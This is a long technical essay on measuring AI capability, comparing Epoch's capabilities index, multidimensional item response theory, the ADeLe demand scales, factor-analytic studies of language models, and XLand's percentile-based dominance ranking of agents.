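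Epoch AI warns that highly specialised systems may receive low scores despite being very capable in their domain. A program that improved only at chess would barely move on the index, or not at all if none of the 41 benchmarks tested anything like chess.

### The evidence for one dimension

Benchmarks tend to rank systems similarly. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five systems in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A methodological note on the page reporting these results gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures.) The small difference between correlations within and across categories suggests that most of what a benchmark measures is not specific to its subject.

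A rank correlation of 0.73 still leaves many disagreements between benchmarks. If scores are roughly normal, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75. The formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π then gives a 77% chance that two benchmarks put two random systems in the same order. The chance that they disagree is therefore 23% overall, about 20% for benchmarks in the same category and 25% for benchmarks in different ones. If every pair of the 17 benchmarks had this correlation, one system would beat the other on all 17 in about 32% of pairs of systems.

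A single-ability model predicts that one system in every pair will dominate the other in expected scores. Comparing that prediction with the observed 32% exaggerates the misfit, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions and systems of similar ability will sometimes swap places by chance. But progress over time makes the model appear to fit better. Epoch AI notes that it accounts for part of the correlation, as Krakauer also found. The systems in METR's tests run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. The swap rate is likely to be higher than 23% among systems released at about the same time, or among successive versions of one program.

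The index also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, and the twelve largest were between 0.19 and 0.30. The weights are always all positive when all the benchmarks correlate positively, so their signs are not additional evidence of a general ability.

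The first component explains half the variance, which is less than the correlations would suggest. If k benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component explains r + (1 − r)/k of the variance, or about 75% for 17 benchmarks at r = 0.73. The component analysis left out benchmarks created before 2023 and systems with fewer than eight results, so it probably covered a narrower range of systems, which would lower the correlations. It also filled in missing scores from those of the five most similar systems. This can exaggerate the correlations, because it assumes that systems with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others.

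### Claudiness

The second component separates benchmarks on which systems act over many steps from benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. The table lists its seven largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
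| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five systems that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The second component is statistically weak. Epoch compared the size of each component with those found in random data of the same shape, and described the second as "borderline significant". The later components were no larger than noise would produce. On this evidence alone, Claudiness might be an artifact of which systems took which tests.

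Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different abilities.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how large the second component looks. Of the seven benchmarks in the table, only FrontierMath Tier 4 is among the twelve that account for most of the weight in the first component. The benchmarks that best distinguish Claude from its rivals therefore contribute little to the first, general component, and a collection without them would look more one-dimensional.

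Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate ability for each of six benchmarks, then tried a single ability for all six, which gave worse results in practice. This is some evidence that one number discards useful detail. But they also tried models with several abilities at once, and those did worse too, so the result doesn't show that adding dimensions always helps.

### Deep and contingent explanations

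Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the system better at everything. In a "contingent" world, systems have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want systems that can do many things and developers do all the work this requires.

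When a program revises itself in the deep world, any revision that raises the underlying ability produces a successor that dominates the current version. In the contingent world, a revision improves only what it was designed to improve. The successor still dominates if its other abilities are unchanged, but if the revision takes resources from them, the two versions may be incomparable. Progress can still be general in the contingent world, but someone has to work on each ability separately.

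AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learnt to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although that training might generalise well to other tasks.

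Both explanations would produce roughly the same correlations, so the correlations can't show which is right. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether it still correlates with the general component. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best systems do badly on them, which could bias the selection towards low correlations. A more direct test would be to train a system on one ability alone and measure the others before and after, because the two explanations imply different effects on those other abilities.

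### Nearly equal scores

Leading systems are now close enough on the index for these questions to affect which one counts as better. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable's 167. If these gaps are larger than the measurement error, the two systems are incomparable, and the overall index ranks Astra first only because of how it combines the benchmarks. This split between mathematics and programming also matches the second component in the older data.

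Epoch has also compared leading systems on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave them tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards for human employees. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both satisfied 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two successors and four other systems. The two successors lead the index, but none of the six systems met the employee standard.

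If one ability determined all expected scores, two systems with the same ability would have the same expected score on any set of tasks, however steep its curve. The tie between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 fits this, since their index scores were only two points apart. If two such systems had done very differently on Epoch's work, the gap would have come from errors in the index, chance, inconsistent grading, or something that matters for this work but that the benchmarks largely miss. The benchmarks could plausibly miss something, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that the systems did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones.

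A company choosing between systems will find the index more useful if it expects to use the system for everything the benchmarks cover, and the work tasks more useful if its business resembles Epoch's.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

An ordering of scores is enough to tell whether a system has improved, but measuring how much it has improved requires something like an interval scale. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

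Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI supports such claims. Measurement takes two steps, from test results to what the test measures, and from there to the capability people care about. If both steps are broadly increasing, they preserve order. For example, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4. Equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in capability only if both steps are very close to linear, and nobody would conclude from those two scores that the first person is 50% better at maths.

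The first step for the index depends on the link function, the curve σ that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a score. Suppose three successive versions of a program score 50%, 73% and 92% on one benchmark with a slope of 1.

| Change in score | Gain with a logistic curve | Gain with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 units | 23 points |
| 73% to 92% | 1.4 units | 19 points |

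With the logistic curve, the second revision was the larger improvement, so progress is speeding up. Replacing that curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% makes the second revision the smaller improvement, so progress is slowing down, though the order of the three versions stays the same. Benchmark data barely distinguish the two curves, which, according to Lewis, explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance in Ho and colleagues' own comparison.

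Changing the link function can change how much each benchmark counts, so it can reverse the order of two versions unless one dominates the other. Suppose version P scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a harder one with the same slope, while version Q scores 93% and 47%. With the logistic curve, the easy benchmark has less than half the weight of the harder one, because both versions are near its ceiling. Q's 5-point lead on the easy benchmark therefore counts for less than P's 3-point lead on the harder one, and P gets the higher ability. With straight lines of equal slope, the two benchmarks count equally and Q gets the higher ability.

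Lewis doesn't think the link function matters much for the broad trend. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same systems, so its graph would look similar without any information about intervals. He is more concerned about the benchmarks, which people design to distinguish between the systems available at the time. If AI progress slowed but each new benchmark spread smaller differences in ability over a wider range of scores, the index might keep rising in a straight line. The formula can separate the two effects only by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape, apart from their position and steepness.

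Ho and colleagues found that the leading systems gained 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Lewis suggests that part of this acceleration may come from the tests. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones, and many of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. He considers this far from conclusive, since the benchmarks may have become more discriminating while the index still measured ability correctly. Another reason for caution is that when Ho and colleagues applied their method to simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

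Changing the assumptions of item response theory doesn't remove the problem. In the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination, so one unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. This gives intervals a definite meaning, but only in terms of the odds of answering questions correctly, which may not be proportional to the capability behind the answers. Mokken scaling lets the probability of success on each item rise with ability along any curve. It can accommodate many more kinds of data, but it yields only an order. On a Guttman scale, each system solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it, which makes the order as secure as possible but leaves no information about the size of the gaps between systems.

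### Replies

One commenter on Lewis's essay answered that the index and METR's time horizon express the same progress in different units. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a system completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

so each equal step in C multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. At the launch of the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling. Steady progress on one scale is therefore exponential progress on the other. Lewis agrees that the two graphs are essentially the same picture, but this doesn't determine which of them is linear in capability. If the time horizon were, then the change from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719, would be a greater advance than everything before Opus 4.5 put together. He finds that absurd.

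The index conflicts with people's impressions in a similar but milder way. Lewis cites Ho and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 may have been about double GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step less noticeable, or that the estimates for early systems are unreliable because there is little data on them.

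Another commenter compared capability with temperature, where the right scale is also not obvious. Different kinds of thermometer disagree between their calibration points, and for some purposes a logarithmic scale would make more sense than Kelvin. Scientists and engineers get by with models that predict the outcomes they need from what they can measure, and they keep checking those predictions.

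The index does fairly well by that standard. It accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same analysis. Anyone can check the claim that five more points go with a doubling of the time horizon, without taking a view on the true units of capability. Like any fitted relation, this one could fail for new systems or different tasks. Lewis's objection applies when someone concludes from such a claim that capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

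Lewis also allows that people can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps without an interval scale. For example, the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, although democracy has no unit. He accepts that capability is closer to linear in the index than in, say, its 250th power. Likewise, a developer might be sure that one revision mattered more than another when the difference is large. Comparing many revisions of similar size is much harder, and showing that a self-improving program makes each improvement larger than the last requires such comparisons. Lewis recommends replacing general questions about capability with specific ones that have their own units, such as how many security incidents AI causes or how much customers will pay for an upgrade.

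## Several latent abilities: the four-axis index and the ADeLe profiles

A single ability scale cannot describe people and language models together. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people who had or were studying for PhDs in other fields got 22% right, slightly below chance, while the best language model scored about 95%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, average people solve 77%, and many models that do well on science questions do badly. If each test-taker had only one ability, whoever was ahead on one test would have the higher expected score on every other. Multidimensional item response theory allows for both results by giving each test-taker several latent abilities.

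### Abilities that add up and abilities that multiply

In a compensatory model, the abilities add up. With two abilities, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where σ is the same logistic curve as in the one-ability model and d is the item's difficulty. The loadings a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability counts on that item. A surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of the other.

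In a non-compensatory model, each item has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the probabilities multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

This suits tasks that require several abilities at once. Summarising a chemistry paper written in Japanese requires knowledge of both chemistry and Japanese, and knowing more chemistry doesn't help a reader who knows no Japanese.

The table compares the two models on one item. In the compensatory model, both loadings are 1 and the difficulty is 2. In the non-compensatory model, both difficulties are 1.

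| System | Abilities | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (2, 2) | 88% | 53% |
| Specialised | (5, −1) | 88% | 12% |

### Four axes for the Epoch index

An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index from September 2026 gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Its developers treated nine groups of people as additional test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

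c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where c is the score from random guessing and all the loadings are positive. The model is compensatory. The developers also tried a non-compensatory version, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

They named each ability, or axis, after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. The last column of the table describes the leading models as of the end of August 2026.

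| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled non-specialists |
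| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Below people, but on old data |

According to the developers, the lead in science reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. Specialists with PhDs got 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 81% for the best model. For the fourth axis, nobody had run the eight most relevant benchmarks on any model released after mid-2024.

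Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit so little data equally well, and repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added two assumptions. The first is that a human expert is at least as good as a skilled non-specialist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still produced different axes. The second favors fits in which each release in a model family is more able than the one before it, with a larger gap if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same four axes.

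To test the fit, the developers estimated how well the model would predict each score if they left that score out. They measured this by the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the omitted scores. The final version beat a one-ability model by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33. Most of this gain came from the extra axes, since four axes without either assumption did only 107 units worse than the final version. However, the comparison doesn't show how many abilities are needed to describe language models alone, because it included groups of people and puzzles that people find easy, which a single ability is bound to fit badly.

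The assumption about releases makes the index more likely to show that a new model has improved. When a model has many scores, the data can outweigh the assumption. But recent models have hardly any scores relevant to the legacy axis, so their positions on it come from the assumption. If a new model had become worse at these older tests, the index would probably still place it above its predecessor.

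Four of the ten final runs described the scores equally well but placed the groups of people differently, mainly lower on the agentic axis. In those runs, the leading models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but close to passing every group in agentic capabilities. The estimates for the leading models barely changed, so comparisons between those models are more reliable than comparisons with people.

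### When one system wins on every item

In a compensatory model, the items' loadings determine whether one system dominates another. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be system B's abilities minus system A's. B has the higher chance of success on an item exactly when

a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ > 0.

The item's difficulty doesn't appear because it is the same for both systems. B wins on every item if this sum is positive for every item's loadings.

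Suppose a test has two items, with loadings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and B's abilities differ from A's by (+1, −1). The sums of these differences, weighted by the loadings, are 1 and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so B wins on both items even though it is worse on the second axis. B would also win on any item whose loadings are a positively weighted sum of those two, such as (0.9, 0.3), however hard the item was. But A wins on an item with loadings (0.5, 0.8), where the sum is −0.3, so adding that item to the test makes the two systems incomparable.

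The axes are partly a matter of convention, so results on the first two items cannot settle whether B had got worse at something all along. Suppose we keep the first ability and replace the second with 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. The first two items now have loadings of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every prediction stays the same. On these axes, B differs from A by (+1, +0.2), a gain on both. The same system wins on each item under both descriptions.

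Requiring positive loadings limits this freedom. The third item would have a loading of about −0.57 on the first new axis, so a model that allows only positive loadings could not use the new axes once that item was included. In the four-axis index, each axis has benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. A substantial loss on any axis therefore lowers the expected score on at least one of those benchmarks, unless gains on the other axes are large enough to offset it.

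Many models also include a general ability that counts on every item. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use the formula

P = σ(α(g + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)),

where g is the general ability and α is the item's discrimination. If a revision raises g by 0.5 and lowers one specific ability by 1, the new version still wins on every item whose loading on that ability is below 0.5. A large enough general improvement can therefore produce dominance despite specific losses.

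The specific abilities help with prediction. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Their method predicted a new model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to only 16 items, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. It did better than a statistical model with a single latent ability. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis.

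In a non-compensatory model, difficulty alone can change which system is more likely to succeed. Suppose A's abilities are (0, 0) and B's are (1, −1). On an item with difficulties (0, −3), A succeeds 48% of the time and B 64%. On an item with difficulties (−3, 0), A succeeds 48% of the time and B 26%. If items can have any combination of difficulties, B is more likely to succeed on all of them only if it is at least as good as A on both abilities and better on one. The axes also cannot be mixed as they were in the compensatory example, because each ability has its own curve in the formula, so a loss on one axis has a more definite meaning here.

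### ADeLe: starting from what tasks demand

All these models infer abilities from the results of a population of systems. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", instead defines the abilities in advance. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes, it has 18 scales:

- Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds.
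- Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual a task is, and its volume, based on how long a competent person would take.

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three examples at each level. A story about where a character will look for an object that somebody has moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

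Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the consensus ratings at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of how to measure models' propensities, describes the rated questions as a single bank of items that makes otherwise very different tasks comparable.

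To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of that scale and keep those that make no higher demand on any other scale. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This is usually about equal to the area under the curve, so it is close to capability as Hernández-Orallo, a coauthor, defines it.

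For example, the language model Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the 3,785 selected science questions right, and its ability came out at 4.3. If the tester repeated each of the hardest questions 500 times, the average score would fall below 40%, but the curve and the ability would stay the same.

The ability also doesn't depend on which other models the tester includes. The ADeLe Team objects to Epoch's index because its scale shifts every few months as models and benchmarks change. ADeLe's scale is stable as long as its annotations are, but replacing GPT-4o with a better annotator could move questions to different levels and change every model's measured abilities.

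### What the profiles show

Zhou and colleagues measured 15 language models. OpenAI's o1 was among the strongest, and older models such as Babbage-002 had very low abilities throughout. Among the models in between, one was often stronger than another on some abilities and weaker on others. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. (The result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 questions.) The gains from reasoning training appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, which had learnt from a larger model's outputs. A small reasoning model can therefore be better at logic than a much larger model but know less. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, likewise reports that newer models generally do better than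 older ones, but not on every ability.

A profile can also explain failures. If a system's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Its large surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for this shortfall, so this reading is non-compensatory. If every ability were a sharp limit, a version with a higher profile on all 18 scales would succeed wherever its predecessor did. In practice, the probability of success falls gradually as demand rises, so a higher profile doesn't guarantee this.

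The ADeLe Team also used the annotations to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with those they do measure. For the best benchmark, 40% of the abilities on either list were on both, and for nine benchmarks none were. For example, doing well on a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also takes considerable knowledge. A developer can't tell from a higher score on such a test which ability has improved.

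### Predictions and weaknesses

To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues used the annotations to predict which questions each model would get right. They measured accuracy by the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The table also includes two rival methods, a version of Llama trained to make the same forecasts from the question's text and a method that used standard numerical representations of the words.

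| Questions | ADeLe annotations | Trained Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ADeLe forecasts' score fell to 0.75, and the other two methods did much worse. The ADeLe forecasts were also better calibrated, meaning their probabilities were closer to actual success rates. Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be the 0.88 score of the forecasts for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts. On unfamiliar tasks, the score was 0.85.

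These results support the demand annotations more directly than they support the ability profiles. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forecasting program on the annotations and the model's past results, without using its 18 ability scores. They also report that six of the scales would have predicted almost as well as the full set.

The questions used to measure scientific knowledge at level 4 in the ADeLe profiles can also demand level 4 reasoning, so a revision that improved only reasoning could raise the measured knowledge too. The scale also becomes less reliable towards the top, because there are few very hard questions and the best models still answer a good share of those at level 5. Abilities above 5 are extrapolated, and they depend partly on an artificial point of zero success at level 20 that the fitting procedure adds.

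Zhou and colleagues say the abilities lie on a ratio scale. Zero has a clear meaning, but verbal descriptions of the levels don't by themselves ensure that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5, so the scales may be only ordinal.

*Nature* published the research in 2026, but the first version of the scales dates from March 2025 and covers only text. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since then, and has asked other researchers to help build new versions.

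### How many abilities do language models have?

Researchers have arrived at different numbers of latent abilities for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews several of their results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (latent abilities inferred from correlations), which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić reported a single general factor. Ilić and Gignac later tried to match benchmarks to a standard list of human abilities but could not get an acceptable fit, so they settled on a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Kearns used five factors.

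| Study | Systems | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, three of them large |

One reason for the disagreement is that these methods find differences between systems. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability doesn't produce a factor if nearly every model in the sample has it or nearly every model lacks it. If all the models could read English equally well, the analysis would find no factor for reading English. But losing this ability during self-training would be a serious regression. A developer who wants to detect regressions therefore needs to measure the abilities that matter, even if current models don't differ in them.

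The team also argues that having only one to three abilities would be inconsistent with how uneven language models are. This doesn't quite follow, because a few factors can explain most of the variance in average scores while leaving large exceptions on particular tasks, and weaknesses that all models share don't affect the number of factors.

Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated strongly with model size (0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). Kearns argues that a dominant factor of this kind is mostly a proxy for size, which has no counterpart in studies of people. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the positive manifold but leaves much of it unexplained.

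Kearns then compared statistical models with and without size as an explanation of the factors. In the simplest model, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. His preferred model added size and replaced a straight-line relation between ability and score with a logistic one, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The switch to a logistic curve accounts for nearly all of the dominant factor's decline, because the logistic model without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. His factors also predicted omitted tasks somewhat better than principal components did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

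The number of abilities need not be a whole number. Krakauer defines an effective dimension,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the amounts of variance that successive components explain. It is 1 if one component explains everything and k if k components explain equal shares. For the two small groups of models in which the leading component's share of the variance fell, his figures give about 1.2 for the earlier group and 1.9 for the later one. This rise is as provisional as that fall.

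Even an ability as specific as planning may have more than one part. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven language models 1,040 planning questions. The models answered directly and with step-by-step reasoning, and eight of them were also tested with files for keeping notes. The researchers concluded that planning involves two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Structural enumeration is working out which situations are reachable and what must happen on every route to the goal.

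The statistical case for two abilities is mixed. A non-compensatory two-ability model predicted omitted answers more accurately than a one-ability model (86.1% against 84.7%). A compensatory two-ability model barely did better, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. But their compensatory model gives both abilities a loading of 1 on every question. Its predictions therefore depend only on the sum of the two abilities, which acts as a single ability, so it could not do much better than the one-ability model.

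They also cite the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. Their published values imply a sample size of nine, although the study had 30 combinations of model and method. With a sample size of ten or more, the criterion would favour one ability.

The format of the questions can hide the second ability. On the task where it mattered most, models that reasoned step by step were right 63% of the time when they only had to answer yes or no, but 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. Kearns's 19 tasks were all multiple-choice, so his data may have been poorly suited to detecting such an ability.

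Better evidence for two abilities comes from changes that affect them differently. In the Qwen family, larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. Compared with answering directly, keeping notes in files raised operational reasoning by about 2 units and lowered structural enumeration by about 1.2. In a non-compensatory model, a system with notes is therefore incomparable with the same system without them. It does better on questions that mainly require operational reasoning but worse on those that mainly require structural enumeration.

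## XLand: improvement defined as Pareto dominance over score percentiles

DeepMind's XLand project used Pareto dominance during training to decide which agents to copy and which to replace. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe each agent by percentiles of its scores across many games. These percentiles don't show which score came from which game, so an agent can count as improved even if it got much worse at some games.

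### Games without a common scale

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional environment in which agents play two-minute games. Each task combines a layout of floors, ramps and objects, a goal for each of up to three players, and a particular set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to keep an opponent in view while the opponent tries to hide. At each of 900 time steps, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it is meeting its goal. A program generates the tasks. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million of them.

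Stooke and colleagues decided against ranking agents by average reward because games differ in how much reward they offer. If a perfect player could earn 800 in one game and 20 in another, improving from 700 to 740 in the first would raise the average more than going from complete failure to perfect play in the second. Dividing each reward by the best possible one solves that problem, but the average can still hide failures, because scoring zero on 3% of games lowers it by at most 3 percentage points. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) had made a similar complaint in *Agent57* about a standard set of 57 Atari games, where earlier programs had good averages but did very badly at several of the hardest games.

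Ranking agents by their worst result would expose every failure, but some XLand games are impossible, such as those that require the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object. Every agent scores zero on these games, so the worst result would stay at zero however much the agents learnt.

Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, are competent on as many as possible, and have broad ability rather than narrow expertise. They note that these aims do not define a total order.

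### From rewards to 51 numbers

The measure has three steps.

1. For each game, find the agent's average reward across worlds when it faces the least favourable mixture of known co-players. (A mixture picks among agents at random with fixed probabilities.)
2. Divide this by the highest such reward that any mixture of known agents achieves in the same game. Game theorists call this divisor the value of the game at a Nash equilibrium. It serves as an estimate of the best possible reward, which nobody knows for most XLand games.
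3. Sort the normalised scores from lowest to highest, and read off every whole-number percentile from the 0th to the 50th.

The 0th percentile is the agent's score on its worst game, and the 50th is its median score. The percentiles also show participation, the share of games in which the agent earns any reward. If the 9th percentile is the first one above zero, the agent earns reward in at least 91% of games.

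Writing P_k(A) for agent A's kth percentile, A is better than B if

P_k(A) ≥ P_k(B) for every k from 0 to 50,

and the inequality is strict for at least one k.

Allowing ties solves the problem of impossible games. Every agent scores zero on these games, so all agents tie at the lowest percentiles and the comparison depends on the rest. DeepMind's summary gives a stricter rule, that the better agent must exceed the other on all percentiles. Taken literally, that rule would never rank one XLand agent above another, because of the ties at zero.

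### Dominance that ignores which task is which

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.95. Neither dominates the other when compared task by task. But sorting each agent's scores gives (0.2, 0.9) for A and (0.3, 0.95) for B, so B dominates A. If B were a revision of A, it would count as an improvement despite scoring 0.6 lower on the first task.

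Percentile dominance compares how many tasks each agent does well, regardless of which tasks they are. If one agent's score is at least as high as another's at every percentile from 0 to 100, that agent reaches any given score on at least as many tasks. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. The XLand rule is similar, but uses only the percentiles up to the median.

Task-by-task dominance guarantees a higher average under any positive weights, but stochastic dominance guarantees only that the average is at least as high when all tasks have equal weight. The equal-weight guarantee still holds if the same order-preserving rescaling is applied to every task's scores. Using stochastic dominance therefore means treating a score of 0.5 on one game as worth as much as 0.5 on any other, which is why B's gain on the second task can make up for its loss on the first.

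The choice of tasks then affects the ranking. If the test included three copies of the first task, A's sorted scores would be (0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and B's (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.95), and the two would be incomparable again. Copying a task does not affect task-by-task dominance. Stooke and colleagues grouped possible evaluation games by how competitive and how balanced they were, and drew equally from each group so that no one type would outnumber the others.

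If an agent dominates another task by task, none of its percentiles can be lower, so percentile dominance never contradicts task-by-task dominance. It also ranks many pairs that are incomparable task by task. Suppose two agents' scores on n tasks are all independent draws from the same continuous distribution. To find the probability that one dominates the other over all percentiles, we can arrange the 2n scores in order and note which agent each one belongs to. Every such sequence is equally likely. By a standard result about counting sequences, the ballot theorem, A's lowest score beats B's lowest, A's second lowest beats B's second lowest, and so on, in a fraction 1/(n + 1) of them. Either agent can be the dominant one, so the probability is

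2/(n + 1).

For ten tasks, this probability is 18%, compared with 0.2% for task-by-task dominance. Comparing percentiles only up to the median raises it further, because one agent has to lead on fewer scores.

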